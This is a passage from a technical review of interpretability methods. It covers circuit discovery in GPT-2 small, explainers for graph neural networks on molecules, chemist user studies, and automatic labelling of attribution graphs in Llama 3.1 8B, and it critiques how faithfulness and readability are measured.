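Wang and colleagues use the term "S-inhibition heads" (S for the subject of the sentence) for the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that attribution patching fails to recover all of them when it removes about 94% of GPT-2 small's edges. Gu, Nair and colleagues attribute this to the heads working together and each getting a low score alone.

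For example, suppose four heads reduce attention to the wrong name, and any three of them reduce it almost as much as all four. Removing one head lowers the logit difference by 0.05, while removing all four lowers it by 3. A method that scores each head by removing it alone from the intact model, and discards every head scoring below 0.1, would discard all four.

Gu and colleagues therefore use attribution patching only to discard edges with very low scores, then prune the remaining edges with Edge Pruning, which adjusts all its masks together. The combined method keeps four S-inhibition heads (two in layer 7 and two in layer 8) at the same final size. It takes 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone and 4 for attribution patching alone.

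The circuit from attribution patching still has a logit difference of 3.13, compared with 3.42 for the combined method and 3.48 for Edge Pruning. A specialist would notice the missing heads at once, but the score is only about a tenth lower than Edge Pruning's, and other edges may account for some of that gap. The study covers one task in one small model, and Gu and colleagues did not compare removing the S-inhibition heads separately with removing them together, which could confirm that they matter as a group.

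### Whether a student keeps its teacher's circuits

Pruning keeps some of the original components, so a researcher can look for a particular head in what remains. A distilled student usually has new weights and fewer layers, and its heads need not correspond to any in the teacher, even if both models carry out the same steps.

García-Carrasco and colleagues compared their pruned models with distilled students. Each student was a smaller transformer, with no more parameters than the pruned model, trained to reproduce GPT-2 small's logits for one task. The students reached only 11–13% accuracy on acronyms and about 2% on names, probably because a few hundred examples are enough to prune a trained model but not to train a new one. These results therefore provide little evidence about what distillation preserves when there is enough data.

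The students did better on the later-year task, where the smaller one averaged 93.2% accuracy. Its size limit left room for only two of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, so it can't contain a layer-by-layer copy of the teacher's circuit. It might still compare the two years in fewer steps, or it might favour high numbers regardless of the starting year, as the almost empty pruned model probably did. García-Carrasco and colleagues measured the students' accuracy but did not examine their circuits.

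A researcher could separate these possibilities by changing only the starting year. If the start moves from 32 to 45, 40 is no longer a valid answer, so a student that compares years should change its probabilities for 40 and 50, while one that merely favours high numbers should hardly change them. If the student matches the teacher on this test, that would suggest it kept the comparison, though it might compute it differently.

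Testing whether both models use the same intermediate steps requires intervening inside each one. For the names task, researchers could find the activity in each model that represents which name occurs twice, then replace it with the activity from a sentence that repeats the other name. If both models switch their answers, they share that step, even if their attention heads differ. The bridges between Gao and colleagues' sparse and dense models allow a similar experiment.

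### Three reasons for a missing pattern

A pattern can be absent from an explanation because the model never used it, because the method lost it, or because another component performs the same function. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to remove the pattern from the original model, since the surrogate or pruned circuit no longer contains it.

Removing the pattern alone is not enough either, because an unused component and a component with a backup both leave the output unchanged. As in the minimality test for circuits, the researcher also has to remove likely substitutes, with and without the pattern. With invented probabilities for a model that starts at 0.90, the outcomes might be:

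| Removed from the original model | Model never used the pattern | Method lost the pattern | Another component does the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The suspected substitute | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The weak point is the choice of substitutes, because nobody can try every combination of components in a large model. A lack of effect may only mean that the researcher missed the right combination. Good substitutes to try are components that are active on the same inputs or send similar information to the same place.

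At least three neurons in Xuanyuan and colleagues' GIN detect nitro groups, so they may be able to compensate for one another. A compact explanation might include one of them and omit the rest. Switching the three off singly and then together would test whether they do compensate. Removing the nitro group from the molecule would show whether the GIN uses nitro groups at all, but it couldn't test for compensation because it silences all three neurons at once.

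Xuanyuan and colleagues also found neurons that detect a clear pattern but contribute little to the prediction. An explanation can therefore have the opposite fault and include a familiar pattern that the model hardly uses. The same removal test detects this fault.

The GNN behind GNNAnatomy's result on MUTAG receives no atom types, so replacing a nitro group with any other group of the same shape can't change its output. No removal test is needed to show that it never used nitro groups as such, and no explainer could find them. For a GNN that does receive atom types, this replacement is a good test of whether it uses nitro groups, because it leaves the molecule's shape intact. If the replacement is chemically possible, it also avoids some of the out-of-distribution problems of deleting atoms.

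GraphTrail's rules for BBBP are a clear case of a method losing a pattern. Its formula agreed with the GNN on 97% of the test data before GraphTrail turned the concepts into subgraphs, and on 50% afterwards. The GNN was the same both times, so the loss must have come from that conversion.

Retraining the model can also make patterns appear and disappear. Geng and colleagues trained a new GNN for each of three runs on Mutagenicity, and two-thirds of LogicXGNN's fragments recurred in all three. LogicXGNN is deterministic, so the other third may reflect real differences between the GNNs. Only 38% of GraphTrail's fragments recurred, but GraphTrail is partly random, so that figure reflects variation in both the GNNs and the method. Running GraphTrail several times on one GNN would separate the two.

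The S-inhibition heads show that two of the reasons can apply together. If Gu and colleagues are right, attribution patching misses some of these heads because the others can do the same work while the model is intact. Removing the four heads from GPT-2 small, first one at a time and then together, would test this. For the heads missing from García-Carrasco and colleagues' pruned models, the test should include sentences with the names in both orders, and should use both zero and mean ablation. If removing the missing heads changes the answers only when the order varies, the prompts hid their role. If removing them changes the answers only with zero ablation, the model needs the heads' average output but not what they compute from each sentence.

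## Studies in which people judge or use the explanations

Musiał and colleagues showed explanations to chemists and asked which ones they preferred, in a study of SEAL, the self-explaining GNN that they had also tested on molecules labelled by a rule. To make its explanations readable, SEAL uses whole chemical fragments instead of single atoms or bonds.

### How SEAL adds up fragments

Before training, a variant of the BRICS algorithm cuts every molecule into fragments. It separates side chains from rings, cuts the bonds that join two rings, and splits off halogens. Dinitrobenzene becomes three fragments, the ring and the two nitro groups. SEAL then passes messages between atoms with different weights for neighbours inside and outside an atom's own fragment:

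$$h_i' = W h_i + W_{\text{intra}} \max_{j \in N_{\text{in}}(i)} h_j + W_{\text{inter}} \max_{j \in N_{\text{out}}(i)} h_j ,$$

where $h_i$ is the vector of atom $i$, $N_{\text{in}}(i)$ holds its neighbours in the same fragment and $N_{\text{out}}(i)$ holds the others. After the last layer, SEAL adds up the atom vectors in each fragment $k$, normalises the result, and uses a small network to turn it into a single number $c_k$. The prediction is the sum of these numbers plus a constant:

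$$\hat y = b + \sum_k c_k .$$

The numbers $c_k$ are the explanation. They add up exactly to the prediction, but a fragment's number may still depend on information from other fragments that arrived through $W_{\text{inter}}$. Musiał and colleagues therefore add a penalty on those weights to the loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{l} \lVert W_{\text{inter}}^{(l)} \rVert_1 ,$$

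where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the weights in layer $l$.

The invented GNN for dinitrobenzene shows the penalty's effect. It gives a probability of 0.10 with no nitro group, 0.60 with one and 0.90 with two. SEAL adds contributions before converting the total to a probability, so we need the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which are −2.20, 0.41 and 2.20. The first nitro group adds 2.60 and the second only 1.79. If no messages pass between fragments, both groups must contribute the same amount, whether or not the other is present. To match the GNN's probabilities for zero and two groups, each contribution has to be 2.20, which gives a probability of 0.50 for one group instead of 0.60.

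If messages can pass between fragments, SEAL can match all three probabilities. Each nitro group could contribute 2.60, and the ring, which receives messages from both, could contribute 0.81 less when there are two. A chemist would then conclude that the ring makes this molecule less mutagenic, when the ring's contribution is actually lower because of the second nitro group. A high $\lambda$ makes this misreading less likely but can reduce accuracy.

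Musiał and colleagues choose $\lambda$ separately for each task. They take the largest value that doesn't make the predictions significantly worse than the best value does. The effect of $\lambda$ is clearest on the molecules labelled by a rule, where the subgraph score measures how well an explanation ranks the planted atoms above the rest:

| Task | AUROC of predictions, $\lambda = 0$ | AUROC of predictions, $\lambda = 2$ | Subgraph score, $\lambda = 0$ | Subgraph score, $\lambda = 2$ |
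|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than four rings | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Phosphorus | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| PAINS | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Blocking messages helps with phosphorus and with counting rings but hurts on PAINS, where the model needs to combine information from distant parts of the molecule. In the large-ring task, SEAL predicts almost perfectly but its explanations are worse than guessing. Musiał and colleagues point out that large rings are rare in the data and usually belong to larger structures. A fragment with a few extra atoms would lower the score, but not below 0.5 unless SEAL also ranked that fragment below others.

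Fragments also limit how precise an explanation can be. Boron is often in a fragment that the algorithm can't split further, so SEAL scores 0.88 on boron for every value of $\lambda$, while saliency found the boron atoms perfectly in a GIN. With the chosen $\lambda$, SEAL also wrongly highlighted some atoms in 84% of the molecules without phosphorus.

### Accuracy on measured properties

Musiał and colleagues also trained SEAL on three measured properties. One is solubility in water. The others are whether a compound blocks hERG, a protein that matters for heart safety, and whether it inhibits CYP2C9, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. They compared SEAL with GIN and with two other standard architectures, GCN and GAT:

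| Model | Solubility, average error (lower is better) | hERG, AUROC | CYP2C9, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GCN | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GAT | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| SEAL | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The solubility error is given in standard deviations of the measured values. SEAL is somewhat less accurate than GIN on solubility and CYP2C9 and about equal on hERG. Musiał and colleagues write that SEAL's AUROC matches or exceeds those of GCN and GAT, but GCN is better on CYP2C9.

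For solubility and hERG, the chosen $\lambda$ was only 0.0001, the smallest nonzero value tried. A $\lambda$ of 2 would have raised the solubility error to 0.54 and lowered the hERG AUROC to 0.81. Because its $\lambda$ is so small, the solubility model can still pass a good deal of information between fragments. This matters for the user study, which was about solubility and presumably used this model.

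### SEAL's fidelity lead

In the main comparison, SEAL has far better fidelity scores than explainers applied to a GIN. The scores here are the shares of molecules whose predicted class changes when the method blanks out the top 10% of atoms (fidelity+) or everything else (fidelity−). Musiał and colleagues write that they blanked out atom features at the input for all models. But SEAL's published figures match a different test in their appendix, which also sets the contributions $c_k$ of the removed fragments to zero. The appendix includes the test with features alone as well:

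| Explanation | hERG, fidelity+ | hERG, fidelity− | CYP2C9, fidelity+ | CYP2C9, fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on a GIN | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| GNNExplainer on a GIN | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| SEAL, features and contributions removed | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| SEAL, only features removed | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

With features alone, SEAL keeps a modest lead in fidelity+ but loses its lead in fidelity−, and integrated gradients does better on CYP2C9.

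The low fidelity− in the published comparison is largely a result of how fragment contributions add up. Suppose three fragments contribute +3, −1 and −1 and the constant is zero. The total is +1, so the prediction is positive, and keeping only the fragment that most supports it leaves it positive. Keeping the fragments with the largest contributions in either direction can change the prediction. For example, contributions of +1.5, +1.5 and −2 also total +1, but keeping only the −2 fragment makes the prediction negative. When Musiał and colleagues ranked fragments by the absolute size of their contributions, fidelity− on hERG rose from 0.09 to 0.28.

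SEAL's explanations may also have been larger than those of the other methods. The limit was 10% of the atoms, but a single important fragment can exceed it, and according to the appendix, the test sometimes removed more atoms than planned.

Removing contributions directly is reasonable for SEAL because the model's final step is a sum, and it avoids some of the out-of-distribution problems caused by blanking atoms. But a GIN has no comparable operation, so the comparison reflects SEAL's architecture as well as the quality of its explanations.

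The solubility results, which come from the test with features alone, show how much the model itself matters. Keeping only the top 10% of atoms moved the GIN's predictions by more than 5 standard deviations for every explainer, while SEAL's moved by 0.64. The GIN's change is so large that it was probably reacting to the blanked atoms. SEAL is much less sensitive to them, which improves its fidelity− but limits its fidelity+. Removing the top 30% of atoms changed SEAL's prediction by 0.91, less than it changed the GIN's with any explainer.

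### Nineteen questions for chemists

Musiał and colleagues call fidelity an imperfect measure, so they also asked chemists to judge the explanations. Each of 19 questions showed a randomly selected compound and nine drawings of it with some atoms in red. The chemists, who all had at least a master's degree in chemistry, picked the drawing they thought best marked the atoms most responsible for raising the compound's solubility. The drawings were in random order, without the names of the methods.

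Seven of the drawings came from SEAL and six other methods: GNNExplainer, saliency, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and input-times-gradient. The other two were controls, one highlighting random atoms and one highlighting random BRICS fragments. All methods highlighted about half of the atoms. If two methods highlighted the same atoms, another random drawing replaced the duplicate.

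SEAL's drawing got the most votes for 14 of the 19 compounds, deconvolution and integrated gradients for five, and input-times-gradient for three. No other explainer got the most votes for any compound. These counts add up to more than 19, probably because methods with identical drawings shared a win or because of ties.

Chance doesn't plausibly explain the result, since a method that won as often as any other would come first for about two of the 19 compounds. But the description of the study doesn't give the number of chemists, so readers can't tell how far the preference extends beyond those who took part. With nine options, a drawing can also win with few votes. If three of ten chemists chose SEAL's drawing and no other drawing got more than two votes, SEAL would win even though seven chemists preferred something else.

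The control with random fragments is a good idea because chemists might like any drawing that marks whole groups. Neither control is among the reported winners, so tidy fragments alone were not enough to win. Whole fragments could still have helped SEAL against the six explainers that score atoms separately. For example, if integrated gradients correctly gave high scores to two of the three heavy atoms in a carboxylic acid group and to some atoms elsewhere, its drawing would look careless next to one that marks the whole group. A study could separate the form of a drawing from its content by adding up each explainer's atom scores within the same fragments and letting all methods highlight whole fragments.

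Highlighting half of the molecule also prevents the study from testing compactness. Octanol has eight carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, and its solubility in water comes from the oxygen's hydroxyl group, while the carbon chain reduces it. A drawing that marks half of the atoms must include at least three carbons. A chemist could only choose the least bad drawing, not say that marking a single atom would have been better.

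### What the chemists were judging

The question was about the compound, so a chemist could answer it without knowing that a model existed. The votes therefore measure plausibility. A method that ignored the GNN and marked the groups that chemistry textbooks associate with solubility would probably have done very well.

The drawings also explain different models. SEAL's drawings explain SEAL, while the others appear, from the set-up, to explain a GIN. *Decoding Chemical Predictions*, which explains GNNs through the contributions of chemical groups, reports that different GNNs may learn distinct patterns from molecules. If the GIN relies on scattered atoms, a faithful drawing should show scattered atoms and therefore lose the chemists' vote. The GIN also predicts solubility more accurately than SEAL, so the chemists' choice of drawings doesn't indicate which model predicts better.

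A fairer study would apply the six explainers to SEAL itself and compare their drawings with SEAL's own contributions, so that all the drawings describe the same model. A vote about chemistry would still not show which drawing is faithful. To test faithfulness, the chemists would have to predict something about the model, such as whether its solubility estimate will rise or fall after a specific change to the molecule.

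Laboratory work can also check an explanation, but the measurement has to go together with the model's prediction. Suppose an explanation highlights a hydroxyl group, and a chemist makes the same compound with a hydrogen atom in its place. With invented changes in the logarithm of solubility, the outcomes might be:

| Change in the model's prediction | Change in the laboratory | Likely interpretation |
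|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −1.0 | The model uses the group and is right to |
| −1.0 | 0.0 | The model uses the group, but the group doesn't matter |
| 0.0 | −1.0 | The group matters, but the model doesn't use it |
| 0.0 | 0.0 | The group doesn't matter and the model doesn't use it |

The laboratory result confirms the highlighted group in both the first and third rows, but the explanation is faithful only in the first. A chemist looking for a better compound might be satisfied with either explanation. The third would not satisfy someone deciding whether to trust the model on the next thousand compounds, because the model missed something important in that row.

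The same distinction applies in pathology, where a GNN can classify a tissue sample from a graph with cells as nodes. A pathologist can confirm that the highlighted cells look cancerous, but the GNN may have relied on other cells.

### A smaller explanation that chemists liked less

Kosan and colleagues describe a conflict between compactness and chemists' judgement in counterfactuals for one mutagenic molecule from MUTAG. RCExplainer flips the prediction by changing a single bond. Another method, CF², needs three changes, which remove the nitro group completely. RCExplainer's answer is better by the benchmark's measure of size, but when Kosan and colleagues showed such cases to several chemists, the chemists clearly preferred the answer from CF².

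Both changes flip the prediction, so both show something true about the GNN. The chemists may have preferred the larger explanation because it is easier to use. "Without the nitro group, the model would classify this molecule as non-mutagenic" refers to another compound that a chemist could make or look up, while a change to one bond may not correspond to any compound.

The evidence is informal. Kosan and colleagues don't say how many chemists they consulted, what they asked or how many molecules they showed. CF² is also less useful than the example suggests. It flipped the prediction for only about 10% of the MUTAG molecules in the test set, compared with about 60% for RCExplainer. For a second molecule they illustrate, CF²'s answer broke the rules for how many bonds an atom can have.

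They describe a similar case for subgraphs that are sufficient for the prediction. On the same mutagenic molecule, RCExplainer returned a very compact subgraph that scored well but that they think would mean nothing to a domain expert. They take the correct answer to be the nitro group with its benzene ring, and CF²'s subgraph overlapped most with it. But that answer comes from the chemistry literature, so the GNN may still have relied on RCExplainer's subgraph.

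### How people read a subgraph

Researchers have rarely studied how people read explanations of graph neural networks (GNNs). Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues (2024), in *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations*, counted only two papers on how to help people understand these explanations. One describes RekomGNN, a tool engineers use to rate a GNN's recommendations. The tool displays properties of the recommended items but doesn't use an explainer, so it can't show whether people understand explanatory subgraphs.

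The other paper describes DrugExplorer, a tool for finding new uses for existing drugs. Its GNN works on a knowledge graph, a network of known facts about things such as drugs and diseases. The tool explains each suggested drug with a set of paths through this network, which users can view at several levels of detail. According to Habibi and colleagues, the experts who tested the tool wanted more specific details. They didn't find the more abstract views useful or consistent with how they usually reason.

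Habibi and colleagues also explain why subgraphs are harder to read than highlighted words or image regions. The same subgraph can look completely different depending on how a program arranges it on the screen, so a reader may not notice that two explanations are identical. Keeping track of many nodes and connections is also tiring. Chemists have an advantage because they all learn a standard way of drawing molecules. Social networks and circuits in language models have no such convention, so the layout could affect the result of a user study as much as the choice of subgraph.

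They suggest that a good tool should let users ask several kinds of question, such as why the model made a prediction, why it didn't make another, and what would happen if the input changed. The study with the 19 compounds tested none of these. Habibi and colleagues built two prototypes that show GNNExplainer's results for Chicago neighbourhoods on a flat map and in virtual reality, but have not yet tested them thoroughly with users.

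### Automatic descriptions of attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues grouped and labelled the features in their attribution graphs by hand, which takes too long for large numbers of graphs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate both steps and propose a way to score the labels. Their nodes are MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron and prompt, they compute

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial m},$$

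where $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the vector of input token $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the logit of a possible next token $j$. The input values estimate how much each token in the prompt contributes to the neuron's activity. The output values estimate how much the neuron raises or lowers each possible answer.

People who label a feature by hand usually look at the text where it is most active. Arora and colleagues found that this can be misleading, because they could explain neurons well from the eight preceding tokens only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depend increasingly on text further back, so a label based on nearby words may miss what activates them.

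ADAG groups neurons that respond to similar inputs and have similar effects on the output. It measures both similarities on a scale from −1 to 1, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.53, while an input similarity of 0.9 and an effect similarity of −0.5 give 0. Neurons with opposed effects are therefore unlikely to be grouped together. A group that mixed neurons for and against the same answer would be hard to describe truthfully with one label. On a set of questions about state capitals, at most 0.1% of the pairs within ADAG's groups had completely opposed effects, compared with 10–23% for standard clustering methods. However, the groups were not sharply separated, and a researcher still has to choose how many groups to use.

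A language model then writes several candidate descriptions of each group. Another model, the simulator, uses each description and the prompts to predict the actual values. The description's score is the correlation $r$ between the predicted and actual values, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. ADAG keeps the highest-scoring candidate.

Arora and colleagues compare the scores of human and automatic descriptions for eight groups from the capitals task, in which the model answers questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. The table gives four of them and the average of all eight:

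| Group | Inputs, human | Inputs, automatic | Outputs, human | Outputs, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Average of eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Automatic and human descriptions are about equally good on inputs. On outputs, the automatic ones are clearly better, which seems to contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who found human labels more reliable. But ADAG chooses each automatic description by its score on the same prompts, and the human descriptions probably weren't selected this way. A fair comparison would score both on new prompts.

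The correlation also does not measure the size of an effect. If a group raises three answers by 1, 2 and 3 and the simulator predicts 10, 20 and 30, the score is a perfect 1. A reader who relied on this description would know which answer the group favours most but would overestimate the group's influence tenfold.

The simulator is a language model, so the score doesn't directly measure whether people can use a description. A long list of the words that activate a group might help a simulator predict every value without giving a person a general idea of what the group does. The score also measures only how well the description matches the values in the graph. These values are gradient estimates from a simplified version of the model, so a description can match them perfectly even if the graph is wrong about the model.

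### Predicting the model from a circuit

Replacing the simulator with a person would turn the same procedure into a test of interpretability. If people had to predict the original model's answers instead of values in the graph, it would also test faithfulness. Gao and colleagues did something close to this when they used their description of a bracket-counting circuit to work out which Python lists would fool the model. But they had spent about a day on the circuit, so their success doesn't show that someone who saw only the finished diagram could have made the same predictions.

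Some of the pronoun circuits from the replication of Gao and colleagues' work would suit such an experiment, because they seemed to choose the opposite of the second name's gender instead of matching the first name's. Suppose readers study a clear diagram of one of these circuits and then predict the full model's choice for sentences in which both names have the same gender. A reader who understands the diagram perfectly will give the wrong pronoun every time. The full model was correct on about 81% of these sentences, so the reader's predictions would match its choices at most about 19% of the time.

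Readers guessing without a diagram would match the model about half the time, as would readers with a faithful diagram they couldn't understand. Readers would score well above half only with a diagram that is both faithful and readable. A score far below half would reveal a readable but unfaithful circuit, which could easily have won a vote for the clearest diagram.
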